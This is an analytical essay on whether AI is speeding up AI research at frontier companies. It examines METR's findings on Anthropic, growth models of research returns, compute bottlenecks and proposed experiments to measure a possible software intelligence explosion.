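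Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company crosses it when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and could plausibly attribute the change to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who had seen only the public version of METR's assessment, thought the company already had.

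### What the companies would have to publish

Companies could publish growth rates without revealing how many chips they own. If Anthropic set its experiment compute in October 2025 at 100 and reported later quarters on that scale, outsiders could see whether the compute had grown faster than before, as Tadepalli suspects. They could test the hiring explanation with a similar index of research staff. The company could publish each figure a year late to reduce the benefit to competitors, though governments would probably want to see it sooner. Mowshowitz supports a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

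Another useful measure would be the training compute needed each quarter to reach a fixed level of ability, reported separately for the main training run and reinforcement learning. METR published no acceleration figures for individual stages. If nearly all of Anthropic's acceleration came from reinforcement learning, nostalgebraist's explanation would look stronger. Help from AI would be more likely if efficiency gains in the main run had sped up too.

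OpenAI's figures would be especially useful for this comparison because its acceleration came in 2024, so a late start with reasoning training can't explain a second one. If its internal models have also improved faster since late 2025, without faster growth in compute or staff, AI would be the most likely cause. The companies could also date their own research discoveries. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush tried something similar in August 2026, using public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to test whether language models had raised the rate of discovery. The companies' own records would measure AI's effect on AI research more directly, provided the companies didn't change what they counted as a discovery.

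Even complete records wouldn't separate AI's effect from everything else that changed at the same time. A company could isolate that effect by running a trial like METR's, but with whole research teams. For a few months, randomly chosen teams would use a year-old model while others used the newest one, with equal staff and compute. The company would compare how much each group's work reduced the training compute needed for a given result. If it also let some teams ask for more chips, it could measure how much of the gain came from AI alone and how much from the extra experiments that AI made worthwhile.

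## Whether each advance makes the next one come sooner

AI could double a company's pace of progress once and then never raise it again. The pace keeps rising only if better AI speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down. Economists describe this balance with a simple model, which Chan and colleagues apply to AI.

### The growth model

Let A stand for the quality of a company's software, with algorithmic efficiency as the measure, and let E stand for the research effort that goes into improving it. The model is

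dA/dt = A^(1−β) · E^λ.

The left side is the speed at which A rises at a given moment. The exponent λ (lambda) sets how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort makes progress only about 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because the extra researchers repeat one another's work. The exponent β (beta) sets how quickly ideas get harder to find.

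People usually describe the pace of AI progress as a rate of growth, such as a doubling every six months. Dividing both sides by A gives that rate:

growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β.

Suppose β is 1 and effort never changes. Each doubling of A then halves its growth rate, so if the first doubling takes one year, the second takes two and the third takes four. To keep A doubling at a steady pace, the company has to keep adding researchers. A then doubles λ/β times each time effort doubles, and this ratio is r, the returns to research effort.

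Full automation changes the picture because the software now does the research. If an improvement halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, E doubles when A does. If it makes training more efficient instead, the company gets better researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that total effort still rises in proportion to A, which they call potentially questionable, since nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. In both cases E = kA for some constant k, and

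growth rate = k^λ · A^(λ−β).

If λ is smaller than β, r is below 1 and the pace falls as the software improves, although A keeps rising. If λ equals β, r is 1 and the pace stays the same. If λ is larger than β, r is above 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last, which is self-sustaining acceleration.

### What the estimates show

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three other economists, provides the evidence that fields such as agriculture and computer hardware need ever more research effort. In the model, this means that β is above 0 in those fields, but r isn't necessarily below 1. If research effort in a field doubles over a decade while its technology improves fourfold at a steady rate, each researcher contributes half as much to the growth rate at the end as at the start. Yet r is 2, because the technology doubled twice while effort doubled once.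 Even with an r of 2, agriculture wouldn't take off, because better crops don't produce more plant breeders.

Bloom's figures are also hard to apply to AI because they count all spending on research, including equipment, as Chan and colleagues point out. A software-driven explosion would increase only the labour, so the relevant r is lower.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r for three subfields of AI. They used the number of papers published each year as a stand-in for research effort, took the average rate of software progress from earlier studies, and calculated which values of λ and β fit both. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning both include values below 1, and one is 0.38 to 2.71.

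Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. For example, the transformer relies on residual connections, which owe a lot to computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the work behind language models. If effort in the wider field grew more slowly than the count, the true r is higher. Ho and Whitfill also had only one average rate of progress for each subfield, so they had to assume that the rate was constant, though reasoning models may since have raised it.

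They also tried a method that uses OpenAI's growth after November 2022. Its compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year, its staff 2.3-fold, and the efficiency of training about threefold. On a logarithmic scale these rates are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Compute made up roughly two thirds of research spending, so

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96.

This estimate of r is just below 1, but it leaves out everyone outside OpenAI whose ideas the company used. Counting them would probably raise r, because academic research has grown more slowly.

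The paper-based estimates may also be too high, because they come from years in which computing power grew very quickly. More chips allowed researchers to run more experiments, and some new methods worked well only because training runs were getting larger. Attributing all of this progress to researchers overstates what they could do with a fixed stock of chips. Suppose effort and efficiency both triple every year, which gives an r of 1. If only half of the efficiency gain, on a logarithmic scale, would have happened without the extra chips, efficiency would have grown by a factor of √3 ≈ 1.7 each year and r would be 0.5.

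Most estimates of r cover only the main training run. Including gains from later training and from the tools around a model could raise r. But Ho and Whitfill note that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than effective compute, so measuring progress by intelligence would lower r. All existing estimates for AI research are based on training efficiency, and nobody knows whether research effort brings similar returns in the efficiency of running models.

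### How long a tenfold speed-up would take

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates across the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40, β = 1.01 and an r of about 1.39. Since λ − β is 0.39, every doubling of A multiplies the pace by 2^0.39 ≈ 1.31, and each doubling takes 1/1.31, or about 76%, as long as the last. Reaching ten times the starting pace takes about 8.5 doublings, which they round up to nine. If the first takes 4.5 months, as it does now, all nine take

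4.5 × (1 − 0.76^9) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

The result is very different if r is below 1, and an r of 0.8 is within the 90% intervals for two of the three subfields. The table keeps β at 1.01 and changes only λ.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Second doubling | All nine doublings | Pace afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 76% | 3.4 months | 17 months | 11 times the starting pace |
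| 1 | 100% | 4.5 months | 40.5 months | Unchanged |
| 0.8 | 115% | 5.2 months | 76 months | About a quarter of the starting pace |

Even with an r of 0.8, software would become 512 times as efficient (nine doublings) in a little over six years, without any human researchers or new chips.

The starting pace matters as much as r. Chan and colleagues start from today's pace, without the initial jump that Eth and Davidson expect from a large automated workforce. If the first doubling took one month and r was 0.8, all nine doublings would take about 17 months, the same as in the accelerating case that starts at today's pace. An observer who saw only the first year or so might struggle to tell whether the doublings were getting shorter or longer.

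The 17-month figure also depends on a doubtful value of λ. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, although extra researchers usually get in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call exponents this high unrealistic. They say the data aren't enough to estimate λ and β separately, but hope the ratio is still about right. The ratio determines only whether progress accelerates, while how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. If both were half as large, the ratio r would still be 1.39, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and a tenfold speed-up would need 17 doublings and about 32 months. By then software would be about 130,000 times as efficient, which may be more improvement than is possible.

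With the original values, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months, so r would have to fall soon after the tenfold speed-up, if not before.

### When people still do part of the research

For research that is only partly automated, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a condition that multiplies three quantities:

(return to research) × (extra research effort from more capable AI) × (extra capability from better algorithms) > 1.

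Each is an elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Together they measure the effect of an improvement over one full loop, from better algorithms to more capable AI, then to more research effort, and back to better algorithms.

The return to research is similar to r, except that effort includes chips for experiments as well as labour. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They take both efficiency and effort to grow about threefold a year, which gives a return of 1.

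To estimate how much better algorithms raise capability, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The trend across models implies that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same amount.

With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles. A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15% for each point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15% more productive. Under full automation, effort rises in proportion to A, so the last two quantities multiply to 1 and only the return to research matters.

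Nobody has measured how much effort a point adds. As a rough guide, Cunningham and colleagues start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's staff said in the survey for Mythos Preview that AI made them about four times as productive, and

4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. They think that fourfold is very likely an overestimate, so the true figure is probably lower still. On this evidence, the loop was not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration.

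The threshold is uncertain, though. The threefold growth in efficiency covers only the main training run. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate of tenfold a year for all of training. Using that estimate would raise the return to research to ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7%, below the 9% they infer. But research effort may also be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster growth in effort would raise the threshold again, unless efficiency growth had also sped up.

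### What METR's findings change

Cunningham and colleagues made this calculation before METR reported that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. Cotra estimates that the doubling took about ten times as much research effort. Replacing four with ten in the calculation gives 10^(1/16) ≈ 1.155, or 15.5% a point, which is right at the threshold.

That figure is probably too high. By October Anthropic had better models than Opus 4.8, so the tenfold gain is spread over more than 16 points. Over 20 points, it would be 12% a point. Cotra's figure also covers only researchers' work, while the condition also includes experiment chips. If the two matter equally, a tenfold increase in researchers' work raises total effort only √10 ≈ 3.2-fold, or about 7.5% a point over 16 points. The same correction lowers the original 9% to 4.4%. METR's findings therefore suggest that the feedback is stronger than it looked,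 but they don't show that it has crossed the threshold.

These are averages over more than a year, but the condition depends on what the latest models add. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If Anthropic's researchers really went from four times their unaided output in March to ten times in October, that 2.5-fold increase would exceed 15% a point if the company's best model gained fewer than about 6.6 points in between. Both output figures are rough, so the comparison is very loose. Anthropic could make a better one by asking its staff the same questions about each new model.

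Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. According to Mowshowitz, METR also found no strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Chan and colleagues had judged in September that the productivity gains were still below the threshold but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

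### Why fast progress isn't proof

A doubled pace would not by itself show that progress had become self-sustaining. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this point with a reproduction number, much like the one epidemiologists use to tell whether an outbreak will grow:

R = χa ÷ σ.

Here a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that reaches the next system, and σ (sigma) is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to a larger one in the next round if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1. R equals r when the whole benefit reaches the next system and the exponents of the growth model stay constant.

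Separating out χ shows how a company could cross the threshold without more capable AI. Suppose a ÷ σ is 1.5, but 40% of the benefit is lost because AI produces more ideas than people can review or test. R is then 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If the company improves its reviewing so that only 20% is lost, R rises to 1.2.

In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and chips make progress faster but don't change R. A company can therefore progress very quickly with R below 1, and a company whose R has just passed 1 may look as if it is speeding up in the ordinary way. The time between an improvement and its use in research also limits how fast gains build up. With an R of 1.5 and a six-month delay, the effect of an improvement takes at least about ten months to double, however much research the company does.

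Companies may also cross the threshold together even if none would cross it alone. Suppose that a gain at either of two companies leads to a further gain 0.7 times as large at the same company, and one 0.4 times as large at its competitor, through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Neither company would reach the threshold of 1 on its own, but their combined gain in each round would be 1.1 times that of the previous round. Secrecy would weaken this effect, and estimates based on Anthropic alone could miss it.

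### Why an acceleration may be temporary

Even if the condition holds today, it may not hold later. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is very likely to help more with some parts of model training than with others, which would produce growth spurts.

Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Doubling that process's efficiency cuts the total from 100 units to 75. A second doubling cuts it to 62.5, and a third to about 56. However efficient the process becomes, the total can't fall below 50. Progress looks rapid at first and then stalls, unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

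Some processes also have limited room to improve. If code already gets 50% of a chip's possible performance, perfect code would only double it. Other algorithms have improved by factors of thousands or more and may have much further to go. Since AI does best where results are easy to check, it will probably help more with making finished models run faster than with designing new kinds of network.

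METR has some evidence of this pattern from an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe, in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model called NanoGPT. Human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1% improvement. The agents found their first improvements more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. The agents' results come from a single run, and later models may keep improving for longer. Still, agents that stop after using up the easy improvements would speed up progress only temporarily.

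A brief acceleration can have large and lasting effects if it comes at the right time. Burtsev simulated progress that gets harder as AI nears the limits of the current approach. With no feedback from AI to research, going from human-level AI to superintelligence took 72 years. With weak feedback, R rose slightly above 1 and fell back well before AI reached human level, yet the same step took only 12 years. With the strongest feedback, it took less than six months. Even when R never reached 1, feedback shortened the step to 53 years. Burtsev chose the feedback strengths for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts.

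A new approach to AI could also start another spurt by giving researchers new things to improve. Progress might then come in spurts, with slower periods while people or AI look for the next big idea. Lambert doubts that automated research will produce such ideas, and if he is right, the slow periods could be long.

Revenue from better AI could help an acceleration last by paying for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues show that this feedback loop adds to the one in which AI speeds up AI research, so the two together could sustain an acceleration when neither could alone. They leave the revenue loop out of their calibration, partly because it works more slowly.

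## Whether more thinking can replace more experiments

If a company had a thousand times as many AI researchers but the same chips, its gain would depend on how far careful thought can replace trial and error. The available data are consistent both with thinking replacing experiments easily and with it hardly replacing them at all.

### Where research compute goes

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that only 9.6% of that went to the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments of various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Some of the experiments were "derisking runs", which test an idea before the company commits to a full training run.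 OpenAI hasn't published how it divided the money among these uses. The total is also uncertain, because it comes from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024 and includes a projection for the last quarter.

Other developers show a similar pattern. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their research spending when they went public in January 2026, though both spent less than a twentieth as much as OpenAI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that Olmo 3, a family of open language models, used 1.49 million GPU-hours for final runs and 6.85 million for development, so the final runs took about 18% of the total. For the speech model Moshi, *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) attributes about 4% of the project's environmental impact to training the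 final model.

These shares probably overstate the fraction of calculations used for experiments. Chips sit idle more often during research, while people fix bugs or wait for the next run, so a dollar spent on experiments buys fewer calculations than a dollar spent on a final run.

A company can also run fewer experiments by learning from its competitors' results, though the leading company has nobody to copy. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier to need less exploration. MiniMax fits that prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't fit it, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds in general.

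Spending on compute has grown quickly since 2024. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's research compute was on course to cost about $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on total compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget by Epoch AI's count. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how much of its 2026 compute goes to experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the capacity to run AI agents is growing 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power is growing 2.6-fold. AI labour is therefore becoming more plentiful relative to the chips available for experiments, even before any gains from better algorithms.

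### How much a thousand times more labour would help

Economists usually describe research with two inputs by the formula

R = (aL^ρ + (1 − a)E^ρ)^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

R is research output and L is labour, whether human or AI. E now means experiment compute, not total research effort. The weight a sets how much labour matters compared with experiments, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between them. If σ is 1, the formula becomes R = L^a × E^(1−a).

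Let a be 0.5, start with L and E both equal to 1, and hold E there while L rises to 1,000. With σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and

R = 1 ÷ (0.5/1,000 + 0.5) ≈ 2.

Almost all the extra labour is wasted, and adding more would not help. The table gives the increase in research output for other values. The value of 0.7 is the estimate for US manufacturing that Erdil and Barnett borrowed, and 0.89 and 2.58 come from AI companies.

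| σ | Ten times the labour | A thousand times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.89 | 2.9 | 15 | about 270 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 | No limit |

The results differ by a factor of about 2.5 with ten times the labour and by a factor of 165 with a thousand times, so experience so far is a poor guide to full automation. In a note on Anthropic, METR (2026) guesses that making researchers about 3.5 times as productive would double the overall pace of research. That would be hard to reconcile with a σ of 0.5 at equal weights, but it fits values around 1 and above about equally well.

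Whether AI progress can keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips also depends on σ. If σ is below 1, research output hits a ceiling, and progress then slows as ideas get harder to find. If σ is above 1, labour can make up for the missing experiments, but progress still keeps accelerating only if r exceeds 1. If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but r is multiplied by labour's weight. Ho and Whitfill put that weight at about a third, which would cut their central estimates of r to between 0.4 and 0.6, too low for a software explosion.

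All this assumes that E stays fixed. If better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, the same chips can run more experiments, and the case for a ceiling becomes much weaker.

### What the companies' choices reveal

Nobody had estimated σ for AI companies until Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu wrote *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They inferred it from how companies respond to prices. Suppose a company always picks the cheapest mix of staff and research compute that will do the job. Then

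ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/c) + a constant,

where w is the wage and c is the price of compute. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, the company uses more of it per employee, and σ measures how strongly it responds. If the relative price of compute halves, a company with a σ of 0.5 uses about 1.4 times as much compute per employee, and its compute bill per employee falls. With a σ of 2.58 it uses six times as much, and the bill triples.

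Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The staff numbers came from a business database that doesn't separate researchers from sales or operations staff. Some of the wages came from financial statements, and the rest from job postings, visa records and similar sources. They priced compute at the cost of renting the chips each company was probably using. They had no figures for most companies' research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024.

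The basic model estimates that σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, is 2.58. The estimate is high because compute became far cheaper relative to wages, and the companies in the data increased their compute per employee by a much larger proportion than the relative price changed. If σ is that high, a shortage of chips would do little to prevent a software explosion.

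The basic model treats a unit of compute as equally useful in any year. But if a company's best model is a hundred times larger than before, researchers may learn little about it from experiments that were informative about the old one. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version, the frontier-experiments model, in which researchers need experiments close to the size of the frontier model. They measured E as research compute divided by training compute, which is roughly the number of such experiments a company could run. This version gives an estimate for σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

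The two results come from the same 27 observations but rest on different assumptions about what counts as an experiment, which can't be tested with these data. As chips got cheaper, the companies also trained larger models, so it is hard to tell whether they bought more research compute because the price fell or because larger models required it. Under the basic model, adding training compute to the calculation should not change σ, but it changes σ greatly. This is evidence against the basic model, but it doesn't show that the frontier-experiments model is right, since that model relies on the weakest data.

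Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute throughout, which fixed the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance. In their data, companies ran the same number every year even as each one became vastly more expensive, so labour seems unable to replace them. If companies actually ran fewer as the price rose, the true σ would be higher. The one-third figure is doubtful even for 2024. It comes from a report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on research compute and $3 billion on training. Epoch AI couldn't tell how OpenAI separated the two categories, so it combined them and found that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of the total.

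Whitfill and Wu tried several variations. Neither result changed much when they used only DeepMind, which had the best wage data. Using only the years from 2020 lowered the basic estimate to 1.49, with a margin of error that includes values below 1. All these checks still assume that research compute is tied to training compute, so they can't test whether that assumption caused the difference.

Better algorithms let companies learn more from each hour of chip time, so the price of useful compute has fallen faster than the price of chips. After a reader's objection, Whitfill and Wu redid their analysis to account for this, assuming that algorithmic efficiency doubled every eight months and lowering the price of compute to match. The same increase in compute per employee now followed a larger fall in price, so companies seemed to respond less to price changes. The basic model's σ dropped from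 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1.

The reanalysis also has weaknesses. It uses a field-wide average, an eight-month doubling time, rather than direct observations of the companies' algorithmic efficiency. It also assumes that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments at the same rate as the compute needed to run finished models. The margin of error around the estimate of 0.89 includes 1. The frontier-experiments result stays near zero because greater efficiency reduces the compute needed for both the experiment and the frontier model.

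Another problem is that the reanalysis adjusts the price of compute but not the amount. If a better algorithm doubles what an hour of chip time can do, it halves the effective price of compute but also doubles the company's effective compute per employee. Correcting both would raise σ again. If everything grew at steady rates, the two published estimates imply a corrected value of about 1.5. So the drop below 1 is weak evidence for a ceiling, and the choice between the basic and frontier-experiments models matters more than this adjustment.

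Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive. The estimates also cover a period when humans did almost all of the research, so even a perfect estimate might not apply to AI researchers who outnumber those humans a thousand to one.

### Getting more from the same chips

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 Forethought research note by Eth's co-author Tom Davidson, collects the main replies to the objection that compute will hold back research. Davidson has consistently argued that a software explosion is possible, but he considers this the best objection to it.

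Researchers don't have to test every idea at full size. If a company can predict the outcome of a full-sized run from one a thousandth as large, it can run a thousand small tests with the compute needed for one full-sized test. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate from very small runs, and that more research could plausibly improve their methods. But researchers may learn little from small runs about what works at ever larger scales, especially when an algorithm helps only at large scale. Shrinking test runs by a fixed factor also speeds up research only once. To keep research accelerating, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolation, so that it could rely on runs a ten-thousandth of full size, and then even smaller ones.

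Some historical evidence suggests that researchers can make progress with small experiments. In the decade before 2025, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so that supply could support fewer and fewer experiments near frontier size. Algorithms kept improving anyway, which suggests that such experiments were not the main constraint. But researchers may have been the scarcer input at the time, in which case losing some large experiments would have slowed progress only a little. With a thousand times as many researchers, experiments could become the scarcer input.

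Experiments can also get cheaper. When an algorithm halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, suppose that labour rises a thousandfold and experiments also become ten times cheaper. Then

R = 1 ÷ (0.5/1,000 + 0.5/10) ≈ 20,

instead of 2. If experiments became cheaper as fast as AI labour became more plentiful, research output would grow at that same rate whatever the value of σ, because doubling both inputs doubles the output. The condition for acceleration would again be that r exceeds 1.

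Companies usually spend efficiency gains on better models, and experiments on those models may cost as much as before. A company that wanted more experiments could stop improving its test models for a while, use the savings to run more tests, and train one much more capable model at the end. This would work if methods developed on the old models carried over to the new one, which is uncertain in the same way as whether results from small experiments hold at larger scale.

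Better researchers can also choose better experiments. If a company can test 1,000 ideas a month and one in 50 works, it finds 20 improvements a month. If its AI researchers learned to recognise the most promising ideas, so that one in ten worked, it would find 100 on the same chips. The gain can't exceed fiftyfold, when all 1,000 tests succeed, but that would still be very large. AI researchers could also stop failing runs earlier and design each test to answer several questions. The people Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed thought research would go about six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee, partly because they would choose better experiments.

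Estimates of σ from other industries leave this out, because they measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, not when its workers become cleverer or think faster. They also come from places where the ratio of labour to capital might vary by a factor of two, so applying them to a thousandfold change is a large extrapolation. They tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI could reorganise in days or weeks, but that seems optimistic if finding the best way to organise research also takes experiments.

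Applied to AI research, economists' estimates for other industries would cap the speed-up from unlimited labour at between 2 and 100 times. Davidson considers a cap below 10 implausible because a practically unlimited number of superintelligent researchers could do so much with today's chips. This is an intuition, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low cap. His best guess is that σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, is between about 0.83 and 1, so he concludes that compute probably wouldn't slow a software explosion until its late stages.

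Davidson's numbers allow for an earlier slowdown than that. With a σ of 0.83 and equal weights, a thousand times the labour makes research about 10 times as fast, compared with 32 times if σ is 1, because the shortage of experiments holds it back more. Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. By a software explosion he means effective training compute growing at least 100,000-fold in under a year with no more hardware.

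### Research that needs almost no experiments

In mathematics, AI can make progress by thinking, with little need for experiments. In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades and settled long-standing questions in optimization. The systems used a lot of compute to think, but nobody had to train a new model to check whether an argument was correct. A computer can check a formal proof directly.

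For mathematics, labour's weight in the formula is close to 1, and this weight can matter as much as σ. Even if σ is only 0.5, a thousand times the labour raises output about 91-fold when the weight is 0.99, compared with twofold when the weights are equal.

Some parts of AI research can be checked quickly. If an agent rewrites the code that multiplies large tables of numbers on a chip, a quick test shows whether the answers are still right and the code runs faster. According to Whitfill and Wu, AlphaEvolve, an agent from Google DeepMind, found improvements that cut the training time of Google's language models by 1%. The gain was small, but it shows that an algorithmic discovery can directly improve training. Cunningham and colleagues note that new network designs are much more expensive to check.

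Success in mathematics doesn't carry over so easily to the design of neural networks. A proof settles its conclusion, given its assumptions, but no existing theory reliably predicts whether a new network design will learn more from a large body of text. That depends on the text, the settings and billions of small adjustments during training, so researchers still have to train the model to find out. They might prove that a training method reaches the right answer faster under certain conditions, only to find that real networks don't meet those conditions.

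Better theory could reduce the need for experiments. Scaling laws already let researchers predict a large model's error from a series of smaller runs, though researchers have to fit the laws to experimental results. If AI systems that are good at mathematics developed a deeper theory of how networks learn, labour would count for more in AI research too. The proofs make this somewhat more plausible, but they are not evidence that such a theory exists.

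### Varying labour and compute directly

Ho and Whitfill think experiments on research itself would reveal more than further analysis of old spending data. They propose randomly assigning different compute budgets to groups of researchers and measuring how much each group improves its software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomise labour as well. Doing this with people would be expensive, but companies could now vary the number of AI agents instead.

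A trial could give one group of teams the usual resources, another more AI labour, a third more experiment compute, and a fourth more of both. Every team would try to reduce the training compute needed for the same result. The results would help estimate σ, which measures how easily labour can replace experiments. If the two have equal weights, ten times the labour with the same supply of experiments would produce about 1.8 times the progress at a σ of 0.5, 3.2 times at 1, and 4.3 times at 2. Research results are noisy, so a small trial might not tell these apart. A thousand times the labour would make the differences clear, with 2, 32 and 266 times the progress. A company couldn't hire that many people for a trial, but it might be able to run that many agents. The teams with extra compute are needed to estimate how much weight experiments carry, because the other groups' results aren't enough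 to determine it.

The company should also repeat the trial with larger target AI models. Whitfill and Wu's frontier-experiments model would be roughly right if teams working on an AI model ten times larger needed ten times the compute to make the same progress, while the basic model would be more accurate if they needed only slightly more.

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. This would cost almost nothing, but people have badly misjudged AI's effect on their own work before, and managers have never worked with a thousand times their present staff.

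Outside researchers could run the trial on small models, using AI agents to do the research. Testing whether the resulting improvements hold at the frontier would require a frontier-sized training run, which Ho and Whitfill note very few organisations can afford.

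## Whether better algorithms still need more computing power

A software explosion requires algorithms to keep improving on a fixed stock of chips. Algorithms have improved quickly for more than a decade, but the computing power used in the largest training runs also grew several-fold a year. If much of the improvement depended on that growth, progress could slow once the growth stopped, however many AI researchers a company had.

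### What compute doesn't explain

Researchers can't observe algorithmic efficiency directly, so they usually estimate how much models have improved, subtract the improvement they would expect from the extra training compute, and attribute the rest to algorithms. The remainder also includes the effect of better data, which provided about two thirds of the gains in a small experiment that Dwarkesh Podcast reported, and any error in the estimate of compute's contribution.

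Such a mistake can matter a great deal. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, reports that the frontier score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared. Training compute has grown fivefold a year, or 2.3 doublings. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points, which leaves

14/4.5 − 2.3 ≈ 0.8

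doublings for algorithms, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. But newer models usually have both more compute and better algorithms, so a trend fitted across models may credit compute with some of what algorithms did. If doubling compute really adds only 2.5 points, algorithms account for 3.3 doublings, or almost tenfold a year.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, tried to separate the two by fitting one formula to 231 models from 2012 to 2023:

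error = a/(N·e^(gt))^p + b/(D·e^(ht))^q.

The error measures how badly a model predicts text. N is the number of adjustable values in the network, D is the amount of training text, and t is the time in years. Better algorithms make each adjustable value more effective at rate g and each word of training text more effective at rate h. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows at the combined rate g + h even when N and D stay the same. By this method's estimate, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, so a given amount of compute became almost three times as effective each year.

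The formula keeps the exponents p and q fixed, so a better algorithm helps small and large models by the same factor. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could change. These fitted almost as well, so the researchers couldn't tell from the data whether the newer algorithms helped large models more than small ones.

### From threefold to sixtyfold

Later estimates differ partly because they cover different things. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates gains of about 3.5-fold a year, based on METR's time horizons instead of errors in predicting text, and includes some of the gains from training after the main run. Anson Ho, who co-led the 2024 study, guesses about tenfold a year for all training in a February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He warns that this guess is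 rough and could easily change.

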